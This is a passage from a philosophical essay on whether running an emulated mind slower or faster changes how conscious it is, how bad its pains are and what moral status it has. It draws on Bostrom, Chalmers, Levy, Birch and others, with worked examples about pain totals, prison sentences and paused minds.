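| Steps per subjective second | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Phi stays the same because the period over which we measure it lengthens as Nell slows down. (The 40 assumes special hardware, since a conventional computer would have very little phi at any speed.)

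When Nell is slowed down, she keeps the same organisation and goes through the same states in the same order, but this doesn't prove that she is just as conscious. As Mogensen states Chalmers's principle, two systems are sure to have the same experience only if they are in corresponding states at corresponding times, and the slowed Nell meets that condition only if we count time by her own steps. But if consciousness consists in organisation, slowing her down doesn't make her any less conscious.

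Slowing a mind down doesn't change how widely a signal is broadcast within it, either. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) discusses Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain", on which a process is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes. Slowing doesn't weaken that influence, because the neurons that receive a signal slow down as much as the neuron that sends it.

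If we measured degree of consciousness by how long, in clock time, information stays available, a slowed Nell would be ten times *more* conscious. So some measures that use clock time go up when a mind slows down.

Only measures per clock second, such as steps or perhaps energy used, fall in proportion to speed. Some theories of consciousness might favour a measure like this. *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) mentions theories that require a certain intensity of information processing, and others that identify consciousness with the energy and shape of a physical field. But the energy in a field at a given moment is different from the energy a brain uses per second. If Nell's signals were just as strong and only changed more slowly, a theory based on the energy in the field needn't imply that she is less conscious.

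### Could a rate be a degree of consciousness?

A measure of how conscious something is should be zero for anything that isn't conscious. The number of steps per clock second doesn't meet this condition, because a laptop takes billions of steps a second and presumably feels nothing. If we counted only the steps that belong to a conscious process, the measure would be zero for the laptop and more than zero for Nell.

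But on Lee's account, a measure of degree must also capture what being conscious consists in. A step counts because it belongs to the right kind of process, and the rate only measures how quickly that process is going. Being alive consists in processes like breathing and burning fat, but a hedgehog is no less alive when hibernation greatly slows them.

A defender of the rate measure could reply that consciousness is more like the brightness of a lamp. Brightness depends on how much light the lamp gives out per second, so a lamp that takes ten hours to give out as much light as another does in one hour is dimmer. I suspect people find it natural to think that a slow mind is less conscious partly because they already picture consciousness as a light, and the brightness of a light does depend on a rate.

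However, dimming a lamp changes how the room looks. On Lee's view, if slowing makes Nell less conscious, something must likewise feel different to her, even though she will never notice or report it. Schwitzgebel and Block doubt that introspection would always reveal such a change, so they could accept that Nell would miss it. But the rate measure also implies that at *r* = 1000 Nell is a thousand times more conscious than she was at normal speed, and that she would describe her experience as ordinary.

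It is also unclear over what period we should measure the rate. If engineers slow Nell by adding waits between steps, her rate is normal during each step and zero during each wait, so it is lower only on average. But a long-run average doesn't measure how conscious someone is. A man who sleeps eight hours a night has fewer conscious thoughts per day than an insomniac, but he isn't less conscious at noon.

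The rate measure also doesn't distinguish one mind at normal speed from ten copies of it at *r* = 1/10, because both take a million steps per clock second in total. In the 2011 thread where Tomasik discussed clock speed, a contributor, DanielLC, suggested that a brain with twice as many neurons, each firing just as often, would produce twice as much happiness. Tomasik replied that extra parallel processing matters only if it adds to conscious feelings. They were discussing how much happiness there is, and steps per clock second seems better suited to that question. At most, it measures how quickly experience accumulates, not how conscious any mind is.

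### Two brains, two pains

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that the quantity of experience doesn't have to be a whole number. He starts with two physically identical brains in the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the view that they produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, while *Unification* is the view that they produce only one experience between them.

Bostrom prefers Duplication, partly because Unification has strange moral consequences. Under Unification, someone who copied a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible state of a human brain, including every painful one, probably already exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause a pain.

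Unification would also make it harder to learn from evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some astronomers get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. We can usually ignore the possibility that we are among them because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, there are about as many experiences of the wrong reading as of the right one.

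Finally, under Unification, whether your brain produces experience depends on distant brains that have no effect on you. At 10:32 tonight your brain might enter a state that no other brain has ever been in and begin to produce experience for the first time. Two minutes later it might stop, because a brain in another galaxy had already been in the state yours enters next. Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, Zuboff, who uses it to argue that all conscious life belongs to a single person.

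Duplication also has a difficulty in an infinite universe, because if there is already an infinite amount of pain, one more headache doesn't increase the total. Under Duplication, though, the headache is still a new pain for the person who has it, which isn't true under Unification.

### How there could be 0.85 of a mind

Bostrom then assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks when one mind becomes two. Suppose engineers split every wire and component of Nell's computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Before the split, the two halves of a wire can't work independently, because if something blocked the top half, the current would flow around it through the bottom half. Afterwards, each half of the computer would continue its own calculation whatever happened to the other. So Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, even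 if nobody moves the two halves apart.

If the engineers insulate one component at a time, part of Nell's experience may double before the rest does. For a while there might be two experiences of the referee's whistle and only one of the players' shirts. But the insulation could instead be equally leaky everywhere, so that each pair of half-components has some chance of acting together and some of acting separately. Bostrom thinks that in some cases like this, the quantity of Nell's whole experience is between one and two.

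He reaches a similar conclusion about a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate is a component that should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose each gate in Nell's computer is inherently random and gives the right output 99% of the time. The chance that a thousand gates in a row all get it right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so her program would hardly ever run correctly. If, with enormous luck, it did, we could ask whether the computer really ran Nell's program or only happened to go through the same states.

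The computer would definitely have run the program if its gates were perfectly reliable, and definitely not if their outputs had nothing to do with their inputs, however well its states matched Nell's. Bostrom thinks it implausible that all of Nell's experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability in between. It can't disappear piece by piece either, since all the gates are equally unreliable.

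He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable, so a computer might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. The quantity of a pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 while the pain felt exactly the same. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache.

### Should we believe in fractions?

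Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a computer that might make us doubt Duplication, or doubt that computation produces experience at all. It runs on water, with a stream for each 1 and no stream for each 0. When you press a button, thin sheets slide into the pipes and divide every stream in two, which leaves two separate computers running the same program. If each running program has its own experience, the button doubles the number of minds without adding any water. On integrated information theory, each half would have as much phi as the whole computer had before the split.

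They suggest that this conflicts with the idea that the amount of experience should depend in some way on the amount of physical stuff. I don't find this very worrying, because a potter can make one cup or two smaller ones from the same lump of clay. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves point out a worse consequence of counting identical experiences only once. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are all suffering in slightly different ways. Making their states identical would reduce three experiences of suffering to one, and this might seem worth doing even if it made the one who suffers least suffer more.

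Accepting Duplication doesn't commit us to fractions of a subject, however. Schwitzgebel and Nelson agree with Bostrom that the number of conscious subjects needn't always be a definite whole number, but they distinguish two ways this could happen. There might be a definite fraction of a subject, such as exactly 0.3589, or it might be indeterminate whether there is one subject or none. Bostrom argues that experience wouldn't vanish suddenly as the gates got worse, but indeterminacy would explain that as well as fractions would.

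Bostrom says we could treat fractions of a mind as a more precise version of our ordinary idea of a mind. But he gives no formula for working out the fraction, so even if we accept that a computer with 99% reliable gates can produce less than one mind, we can't say whether it produces 0.99 of a mind or 0.2.

Bostrom also uses fractions to answer Chalmers's argument about Joe, a man whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon chips. Joe might keep seeing the same bright red while the quantity of his experience falls, in which case he isn't wrong about how anything looks to him. Mogensen objects that this leaves open what happens once every neuron has been replaced. If a fall in quantity never changes what the experience is like, the silicon robot must see bright red too. If the bright red lasts until the final replacement and then disappears, the experience has ended suddenly. Chalmers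 thought such a sudden end implausible, and Bostrom didn't dispute that.

Bostrom could reply that if the quantity of experience has already fallen to a millionth of a mind's, hardly any disappears at the final step. This seems a fair reply if the idea of a millionth of a mind makes sense, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that it does.

### Why slow isn't partial

Even if Bostrom is right about fractions, slowing a mind doesn't produce one. In his cases, it is unclear whether the program is really running, or how many times. When reliable hardware runs Nell at *r* = 1/10, every step still happens once, because of the steps before it. If the referee had blown her whistle a moment earlier, Nell would have heard it a moment earlier in her own time. By Bostrom's standard, the computer is running her program exactly once.

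Some details of his paper support this reading. He says that the quantity of experience can vary even when its length and quality stay fixed, whereas slowing a mind changes how long its experience lasts in clock time. When he discusses how long two circuits must stay separate to produce a second stream of experience, he measures that time relative to the computer's speed.

Slowing could still reduce the quantity indirectly. If Nell's computer had to hold each signal ten times as long, more signals might leak away and its parts might become less reliable. Bostrom might then count less than one mind. But the errors would cause this reduction, so a slow computer with a better memory would produce the full amount.

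### Is a less conscious pain less bad?

Suppose, despite all this, that a slowed mind really is less conscious. It doesn't follow that its pains are less bad. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda for philosophers, includes the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are, in a way that affects how bad they are. There are two main possibilities. The badness of each minute might be

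intensity × degree of consciousness

or it might depend on intensity alone, with any effect of degree already included.

In ordinary cases, it is easy to count the effect of reduced consciousness twice. Suppose a nurse sedates a man with a broken wrist, and his pain drops from 8 to 4. It would be a mistake to then halve the 4 to 2 because he is only half as conscious, since the 4 is how much his wrist hurts while he is sedated and so already includes the effect.

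Degree of consciousness can matter separately from intensity only if two equally intense pains can differ in how conscious they are. It is hard to think of a clear example. A woman absorbed in a film may barely notice her sore knee. Her pain may be as intense as usual but less conscious, or her knee may just hurt less while she isn't attending to it. *Mind and Value* also raises the question of whether attention affects the value of an experience apart from changing how intense it feels, and the example doesn't settle that.

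One argument for multiplying is that consciousness is what makes pain bad. A surgeon's cut sets off signals in an unconscious patient's nerves, but the patient feels no pain. If no consciousness means no badness, half as much consciousness might seem to mean half the badness. This doesn't follow. A tomato plant dies without light, but twice as much light doesn't produce twice as many tomatoes.

We would have a better reason to multiply if experience came in fractional quantities, as Bostrom suggests. If there were 0.3 of a headache, it would presumably be 0.3 times as bad as a whole one, just as three headaches are three times as bad as one. But we have seen no reason to think that slowing a mind reduces its quantity of experience.

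### Counting the slowing twice

Let's grant both doubtful assumptions, that Nell's degree of consciousness, *D*, equals her speed factor, *r*, and that we should multiply the badness of her pain by *D*. Her headache has a badness of 5 per minute and lasts 10 subjective minutes, which take 100 minutes by the clock at *r* = 1/10 and one minute at *r* = 10. The calculations below don't come from any of the works discussed here.

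| How we add up the pain | *r* = 1/10 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 100 × 5 = 500 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Clock time, multiplied by *D* | 100 × 5 × 1/10 = 50 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 | 1 × 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Subjective time | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Subjective time, multiplied by *D* | 10 × 5 × 1/10 = 5 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 | 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 |

If we use clock time and multiply by *D*, the total is 50 at every speed, the same as if we use subjective time and ignore *D*. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by *r*, so if *D* equals *r*, the two methods do the same multiplication.

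So two people can agree about how bad Nell's headache is even if one thinks she is a tenth as conscious for 100 minutes and the other thinks she is fully conscious for 10 minutes of her own time. Similarly, someone walking at a tenth of her usual speed covers the same distance in 100 minutes as she usually does in 10.

The total of 5 comes from using subjective time *and* multiplying by *D*. That counts the slowing twice:

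100 clock minutes × 1/10 × 5 × 1/10 = 5

This adjusts for speed twice, like calculating how far a walker went and then dividing the distance by ten because she walked slowly. For a mind run at ten times normal speed (*r* = 10), the same mistake makes a headache that should count for 50 count for 500.

The double discount also gives strange results when one computer runs two minds. Campero and colleagues mention that Derek Shiller has asked whether the experiences of separate programs would merge if a machine alternated between their steps. The experiences seem more likely to stay separate, since neither program affects what the other does.

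Suppose that Nell and another emulation, Omar, will each have a headache lasting 10 subjective minutes, again with a badness of 5 per minute. The computer could run Nell's headache at normal speed and then Omar's, which would take 20 minutes. Or it could alternate between one step of hers and one of his, which would also take 20 minutes but would run each of them at *r* = 1/2. With the double discount, each headache would then have a badness of 10 × 5 × 1/2 = 25, so the two together would have a badness of 50 instead of 100. But the computer goes through the same steps in the same total time either way, and it is hard to believe that changing their order could remove half the pain.

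The clock total with the discount is still 100, because each headache lasts 20 minutes at half the degree. But this agreement holds only if *D* equals *r* exactly. If Nell kept a third of her consciousness at a tenth of her speed, her original headache would have a clock total of 100 × 5 × 1/3, or about 167. Anyone who adds up pain this way therefore has to explain why consciousness should fall in exact proportion to speed.

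Combining subjective time with a lower degree of consciousness isn't always a mistake. Suppose that engineers slow Nell to *r* = 1/10 and also simplify her program, and that the simplification reduces her degree of consciousness to 0.8. If degree matters apart from intensity, and her pain is still as intense as before, the total is 10 × 5 × 0.8 = 40. The reduction is due to the simplification, so the total would still be 40 if they ran the same simplified program at normal speed.

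## Does being less conscious mean having a lower moral status?

A nurse has two patients, one with a broken hip and one with a sore throat. She treats the hip first because there is more pain to relieve, but she doesn't think the patient with the sore throat matters less.

Her choice depends on how much welfare is at stake for each patient at that moment. This is different from moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, ties moral status to the *capacity* for consciousness, so a patient under general anaesthetic still has it although she feels nothing.

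A less conscious mind could therefore count for less in two ways. It might have less at stake, if reduced consciousness makes its pains milder or less bad. Or it might have a lower moral status, so that its pains deserve less weight from others even if they are just as bad for it. The calculations for Nell's headache were about the first. A lower status would also affect what others may do to her, such as whether they may lie to her, copy her or delete her.

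### Three models of status

On a *threshold model*, every being that meets some condition, such as being conscious at all, has the same moral status. On other models, status comes in degrees. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, distinguishes two ways this could work. All beings with status might have the same protections, with some beings' protections counting for more than others', or different levels of status might bring different kinds of protection.

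Suppose a laboratory could spare either a woman or a mouse some pain that would be equally bad for each.

| Model | Whose pain counts for more? | Does the woman have protections that the mouse lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Neither | No |
| Weight that rises by degree | The woman's | No, but hers count for more |
| Levels with different protections | Perhaps neither | Yes, for example nobody may experiment on her without her consent |

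Joshua Shepherd's *The moral status of conscious subjects* quotes the ethicist David DeGrazia describing a version of the second model. On this sliding scale, conscious animals that aren't persons deserve consideration in proportion to their cognitive, emotional and social complexity. A chimpanzee would presumably have a higher status than a mouse.

Mikeda proposes giving more weight to an AI system's welfare as the evidence that it is conscious gets stronger. This weighting reflects our uncertainty about whether the system is conscious, not its degree of moral status. A program with a one in ten chance of being fully conscious may well have either full moral status or none. A being that is definitely a tenth as conscious as we are is a different case, and we would need an argument to show that it has a tenth of our moral status.

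### From degrees of consciousness to degrees of status

Such an argument might go like this:

1. A being has moral status because it is conscious.
2. Some beings are more conscious than others.
3. If a property gives a being its status, having more of that property gives it a higher status.
4. So more conscious beings have a higher status.

To apply this to a slowed mind, we would also have to assume that slowing makes a mind less conscious, which we have found little reason to believe. The second step is also true only if the correct theory of consciousness allows for degrees.

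Even if moral status depends on consciousness, and consciousness comes in degrees, it's doubtful that moral status must come in degrees too. People get the vote at eighteen, and age comes in degrees, but an eighty-year-old doesn't get more votes than a twenty-year-old. Anyone who thinks moral status works differently has to explain why.

The third step also has strange results on integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by phi. In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer points out that some very simple systems would then be more conscious than a human. One example is an expander graph, a network whose parts are all closely linked despite having few connections. If status rose with phi, a machine built this way could matter more than a human. Kammerer concludes that if the theory is true, consciousness is very unlikely to be the mark of status. We could instead conclude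 that consciousness gives a being status but that more of it doesn't give a higher status.

Shepherd offers a better reason to believe in degrees of status. He starts from what is valuable in a mental life and argues that it always involves feelings, such as the pleasantness of pleasure or the gnawing of boredom. A being with a richer mental life can have both better and worse experiences. He measures richness by how many kinds of features a being can experience, how many of them it can combine in one experience, and how coherent its experiences are over time. He thinks that if status depends on richness, it isn't obvious that humans have a higher status than many other animals.

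But Shepherd's argument is about how rich experience can be, and in Lee's comparison richness belongs to the room, not the light. Richness also seems to affect how much is at stake. If a woman can suffer in more ways than a mouse, an illness may be worse for her, and we already count that when we judge how bad the illness is. Giving her suffering extra weight for the same reason would count the same fact twice.

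### Equal weight for equal interests

We can often explain why people take priority over mice without giving people a higher moral status. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. He holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests, but on this view it doesn't matter how conscious the being is beyond that.

Suppose a dog and a snail are each in pain for ten minutes, the pain is equally bad for both at 4 units per minute, and the snail is half as conscious as the dog. If equal interests have equal weight, each pain counts for 40. If weight rises with consciousness, the dog's might count for 40 and the snail's for 20. Being less conscious may dull the snail's pain, but the figure of 4 already reflects that. Halving the snail's total therefore means holding that its pain matters less even though it is as bad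 for the snail as the dog's is for the dog, and it is hard to see what could justify this.

We can give equal weight to equal interests and still treat a woman and a mouse differently, because the woman normally loses more by dying. We can therefore keep many of our judgments about people and animals without ranking their moral status.

The view is less convincing when we compare people with each other. An old man with few plans seems to have less to lose than an ambitious student, but most of us think murdering him would be just as wrong. A model with levels can explain this if both have the same right to life. But that right would have to depend on something they share equally, so the explanation doesn't support the idea that status rises with consciousness.

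### Does consciousness give a being its status?

The first step of the argument is also controversial. To support it, Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, which feel nothing. He would save the human, but he is unsure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong that zombies don't matter.

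His explanation is that nothing can be meaningful to a being that isn't conscious. Friendship and knowledge may be worth more than the experience of having them, but without any experience there is nobody they could be good for, at least in the full sense.

Chalmers thinks a being can have moral status without being able to feel pleasure or pain. He imagines "Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*, who consciously think, perceive and pursue goals but never feel good or bad. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He then considers people who have only very faint feelings. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is strange for a Vulcan to matter far less. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which he finds obviously false.

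The point about real people also counts against other sliding scales. If some people turned out to be slightly less conscious than others, few of us would conclude that they had a slightly lower status. But Chalmers's point about small differences could also count against his own view. If a tiny difference in feeling can't make a huge difference to status, perhaps the difference between no consciousness and the faintest consciousness can't make one either.

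Chalmers tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full status. A creature that experienced only a slight brightness would then have partial status at most, and he isn't sure it would have any. On this view, a being gets full status by having the right kind of consciousness, regardless of how conscious it is.

Neil Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, argues that consciousness matters much less to moral status. He reports that, apart from pain, his experiences seem weak. When a John Coltrane solo absorbs him, its uplifting effect doesn't seem to come from how it feels. He asks, not entirely seriously, whether this makes him matter less than a kitten.

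Levy argues mainly against the view that phenomenal consciousness makes us inviolable, so that nobody may sacrifice one of us for a greater benefit to others. If any amount of consciousness is enough, mice are inviolable too, and it would be wrong to trap even a few to protect grain that many people need. If protection depends on how rich a being's experience is, humans may not deserve the most protection. Mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-detecting cell, compared with our three, and platypuses can sense electric fields, so for all we know their experience is richer than ours.

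Levy thinks that functional capacities, rather than phenomenal consciousness, could account for all or most of moral status. He emphasizes access consciousness, the availability of information throughout a mind. A person needs access consciousness to have a point of view or to stand behind what she says, and Levy doesn't see what phenomenal experience adds. He imagines Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while the rest of his mind works normally. If Donald makes a string of racist remarks, we would hold him responsible for all of them, including those he made while he felt nothing.

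The example shows that a person doesn't have to be conscious at every moment to be responsible. But Donald keeps the capacity for consciousness throughout, which is all Chalmers requires for moral status. A better test would be a being that could never be conscious, such as a robot child whose mother begs you not to dissect it. Levy suspects that dissecting it would be almost as wrong as dissecting a human child, but other philosophers think it wouldn't wrong the robot at all.

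His argument about the mice also doesn't weaken Singer's view that equal interests have equal weight. On that view, we may trap the mice when people would lose more by starving than the mice would by dying.

### What do people think?

Chalmers says his judgment about the five zombies is common but not universal. A survey suggests that people disagree about such questions more than many theories of moral status assume. In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) asked 1,493 people directly about consciousness and moral status, presented them with moral dilemmas, and asked which of various entities were conscious and which had moral status.

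The main survey had 1,143 respondents, some paid and some volunteers. Hirschhorn and colleagues used about 30% of this sample to explore the data and preregistered their plans for the rest. A separate study of 350 people replicated the main findings.

*The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* reports that participants' judgments about consciousness and moral status were strongly linked, but that they sometimes gave moral status to things they didn't think were conscious and sometimes denied it to things they did. Participants fell into groups that decided moral status in different ways, and their personal backgrounds helped predict which group they were in.

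This is evidence about what people believe, and most people could be wrong. Volunteers and paid respondents may not represent the wider public, and some may have understood "conscious" as awake or intelligent. The strong link doesn't show that people think moral status rises with consciousness, because we would also expect a link if they believed in a threshold. But the results make it risky to base a theory on what everyone supposedly finds obvious about zombies.

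### When there is no fact about whether a being is conscious

If a snail is a borderline case of consciousness, and moral status requires consciousness, then there may be no fact about whether the snail has moral status. This is different from having a low moral status. If we gave the snail's interests half the weight of a dog's, we would be treating the snail as though it definitely had half a dog's moral status.

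Birch (2021), in *Ethics and the Mind-Body Problem*, thinks the problem is mild if "conscious" is vague only in the way that "bald" is. There may be few or no borderline species alive today, and the borderline cases among our maternal ancestors probably died long ago.

Birch (2022) is more worried about another kind of indeterminacy, which he thinks follows from a popular form of materialism. On this view, consciousness is a physical property, but we apply our concept of it to our own experiences, and the concept doesn't describe that property. In humans, these experiences may occur with both a type of brain activity found only in mammals and a more general way of processing information that many animals share. Nothing in our use of the word "conscious" determines which it refers to. He concludes that, if this is right, many birds, fish, insects and octopuses have indeterminate moral status.

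Birch describes an experiment by Crook in which octopuses injected with acid groomed the injection site. A local anaesthetic stopped the grooming, and the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received the drug. We would normally treat this as evidence of pain and look for more. But if Birch is right about this form of materialism, no further experiment could tell us whether the octopuses consciously feel pain, because there would be nothing more to find out.

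Kammerer uses indeterminacy to argue that consciousness can't be the basis of moral status. Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, sets out the argument in steps before criticising it:

1. For a wide range of beings, it is indeterminate whether they are conscious.
2. If consciousness determines moral status, it is also indeterminate whether these beings have moral status.
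3. But moral status isn't indeterminate for a wide range of beings.
4. So consciousness doesn't determine moral status.

The third step is plausible because we have to decide how to treat these animals. Someone who wants to know whether she may boil a lobster alive needs a moral reason. If no fact settled whether the lobster is conscious, she could only decide how to use the word "conscious", and that seems an arbitrary basis for her choice.

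Dung replies that a few borderline cases are not a problem, because morality has them anyway. Perhaps you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no duty to give a million. One cent surely can't decide whether you have a duty, so for some amounts it is indeterminate whether you ought to give that much. He adds that any other plausible basis for moral status, such as having preferences or being rational, would have borderline cases too.

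This is a good reply to worries about ordinary vagueness, but it doesn't help if most animals are affected. Dung avoids that result by preferring a different form of materialism, on which our concept of consciousness has more content. For example, we believe that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, and on this view such beliefs help determine what "consciousness" refers to. He argues partly that the alternative would cause serious trouble for ethics. That isn't a strong reason to reject a theory of mind, since the truth about minds might be inconvenient. Kammerer rejects Dung's defence in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*.

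Kammerer also has an argument that doesn't depend on indeterminacy. We are confident that consciousness matters largely because pain seems obviously bad when we attend to it. But if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about the nature of consciousness, so perhaps we shouldn't trust it about the value of consciousness either. Dung answers that introspection can be wrong about whether pain is physical and still be reliable about whether we are in pain. He also sees no conflict in pain being both physical and bad. This seems right, although it leaves us with less certainty that pain is bad than we thought we had.

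### One mind at three speeds

At normal speed, Nell can recognise a friend's voice, regret a remark and plan her summer. At *r* = 1/10 she can do all of these things, only more slowly. A chess player who sends one move a week by post can be just as good as he is across a board. In the same way, Nell keeps her abilities when she slows down, and at *r* = 0 her program stops altogether. Her status at each speed depends on what gives her status in the first place:

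| What status depends on | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1/10 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity for any consciousness | Full | Full | Full, if a paused program keeps the capacity |
| How rich her experience can be | High | Just as high | Just as high, on the same condition |
| Abilities such as conscious thought | Highest level | Highest level | Highest level, on the same condition |
| Being conscious now | Full | Full | None |
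| How conscious she is now, if that equals *r* | 1 | 1/10 | 0 |

So if status depends on capacities, it stays the same when Nell slows down. Mikeda leaves questions about the speed of experience open, but her framework supports the same conclusion. Under it, what we owe an AI system depends on five features other than speed: consciousness, good or bad feelings, awareness of its own mental states, a sense of itself over time, and the ability to pursue goals.

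Whether a paused Nell still has her capacities is less clear. A sleeping woman's brain remains active, but Nell's program does nothing until someone restarts it. One could argue that a stored program only makes a conscious mind possible, as a recipe makes a cake possible. However, surgeons sometimes cool a patient until her brain shows no electrical activity and then revive her, and nobody thinks she loses her moral status while she is cold. If Nell's stored state preserves her memories and plans, and a computer can run it again, she seems more like the patient than the recipe.

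Slowing Nell down would change her moral status under several assumptions. One is that her status depends on how conscious she is now, and that she becomes less conscious as she slows. Another is that a mind needs a minimum speed to be conscious. But even then, she would lose the capacity for consciousness only if nobody could speed her up again.

One theory Shepherd lists bases moral status on being able to take part in the kind of relationship in which one person raises another. If Nell slowed to *r* = 1/1000 while everyone else kept their usual pace, she could hardly take part in such a relationship with them, though she still could with other emulations at her speed. If engineers slowed her by simplifying her program, she might also lose abilities that matter to her status, and running the simplified program faster would not restore them.

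The idea that status is proportional to speed has an especially bad consequence. If deleting Nell is less wrong when her status is lower, engineers could make deleting her a thousand times less wrong by first slowing her to *r* = 1/1000. At *r* = 1000, deleting her would be a thousand times worse than killing an ordinary person.

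## How should slow, fast and paused minds be treated?

Nell can keep the same moral status at every speed and still need different treatment when her speed changes. Suppose she is running at *r* = 1000 with a bad headache, and a man named Tom has just broken his wrist. Only one doctor can help them, and whoever is treated second will be in pain for ten more minutes by the clock.

### Whose pain comes first?

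Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask about a similar case in the passage that Tomasik quoted to open the 2011 thread. Is it more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's, because the AI goes through more pain in each second of delay? If a pain has a badness of 5 per minute and continues until the doctor arrives, a ten-minute wait adds this much:

| Who waits | Added pain by subjective time | Added pain by clock time |
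|---|---|---|
| Nell at *r* = 1000 | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Tom | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Nell at *r* = 1/1000 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 10 × 5 = 50 |

If we measure the waits in subjective time, the doctor should treat the fast Nell first, because she would feel almost a week of pain while waiting. Tom should come next and the slow Nell last, because she would feel only 0.6 seconds of pain. In clock time, all three waits are equally bad, so the doctor could choose the order at random.

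But a fast mind may recover before anyone can reach it. If Nell's headache would pass by itself after ten subjective minutes, it would be over in 0.6 seconds at *r* = 1000, so the doctor should go to Tom on either view.

Engineers could also pause Nell while the doctor sets Tom's wrist. If she feels nothing while paused, her wait adds no pain by either measure.

### Slowing a pain that nobody can stop

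Now suppose that engineers can neither treat Nell's pain nor pause her, but they can change her speed. Whether they should slow her down depends on what will end the pain. It might end after 60 minutes of her own time, or it might last until a repair arrives in ten clock hours. With a badness of 5 per minute, the totals are:

| What ends the pain | How we measure it | *r* = 1/10 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 |
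|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 subjective minutes pass | Subjective time | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 subjective minutes pass | Clock time | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| The repair arrives | Subjective time | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| The repair arrives | Clock time | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The engineers can choose Nell's speed without deciding whether clock time or subjective time is the right measure of her pain. If the pain has to run its course, they should speed her up, so that it ends sooner by the clock but feels just as long to her. If it will last until she is repaired, they should slow her down, so that she experiences less of it in the same clock time.

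The views conflict if the pain would last 60 subjective minutes but the repair could end it sooner. At *r* = 1/100, Nell would feel only six subjective minutes of pain before the repair, so the subjective total would be 30 and the clock total 3,000. At *r* = 10, all 60 subjective minutes would pass in six clock minutes, so the subjective total would be 300 and the clock total 30. The engineers may be able to avoid the conflict by slowing her to *r* = 1/100 with added waits in which she feels nothing. She would then be in pain for only six of the 600 clock minutes, and the total would be 30 on both views.

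### A four-year sentence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask what a court should do with an uploaded criminal sentenced to four years. At *r* = 1000, four clock years contain 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years pass in about a day and a half. At *r* = 1/1000, four clock years contain only about a day and a half of subjective time, and four subjective years take 4,000 clock years.

If the aim is to make the criminal's time in prison as unpleasant as a human's would be, the length of the sentence depends on how we measure unpleasant experiences. It should be four subjective years on the subjective view and four clock years on the clock view. The clock view is hard to accept here, because it means that a fast mind could experience 4,000 years of prison for a crime that would get a human four.

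But prison sentences have other purposes. If the criminal is a fraudster, the court may want to keep her away from people's savings, and the savers live in clock time. Reform presumably takes subjective time, since she has to do the thinking herself. A court could separate these aims by imprisoning her for four subjective years and then banning her from handling money until four clock years have passed.

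It could also run her at *r* = 1 for the whole sentence, so both measures give four years. But if her friends stayed at *r* = 1000, they would live through 4,000 years before her release, a loss no human prisoner faces.

### How slowing can harm someone who doesn't notice it

Slowing can harm Nell even if every moment feels the same to her. One reason is that her computer may not last. If it will run for another 50 clock years, she can have 50 more subjective years at normal speed but only five at *r* = 1/10. She therefore loses nine-tenths of her remaining life if we count subjective time. If we count clock time, she has 50 years of experience either way, but she would still write fewer novels when slowed.

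We may not know when the computer will stop. If there is a 1% chance each year that something destroys it, Nell can expect about 100 more years by the clock. At *r* = 1/1000, that is 36.5 days of her own time.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do most of the work. He expects their minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, and thinks they could then retire very cheaply by running slowly. The main limit on a slow retiree's life would be the instability of the civilisation around her. From earlier periods of history, Hanson roughly estimates that the age of emulations might last only a year or two by the clock. A retiree at *r* = 1/1000 would reach its end within 18 hours of her own time.

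Bostrom and Shulman have a similar worry about ordinary humans. If wars and revolutions happened at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. A slowed emulation would face even more in each subjective year.

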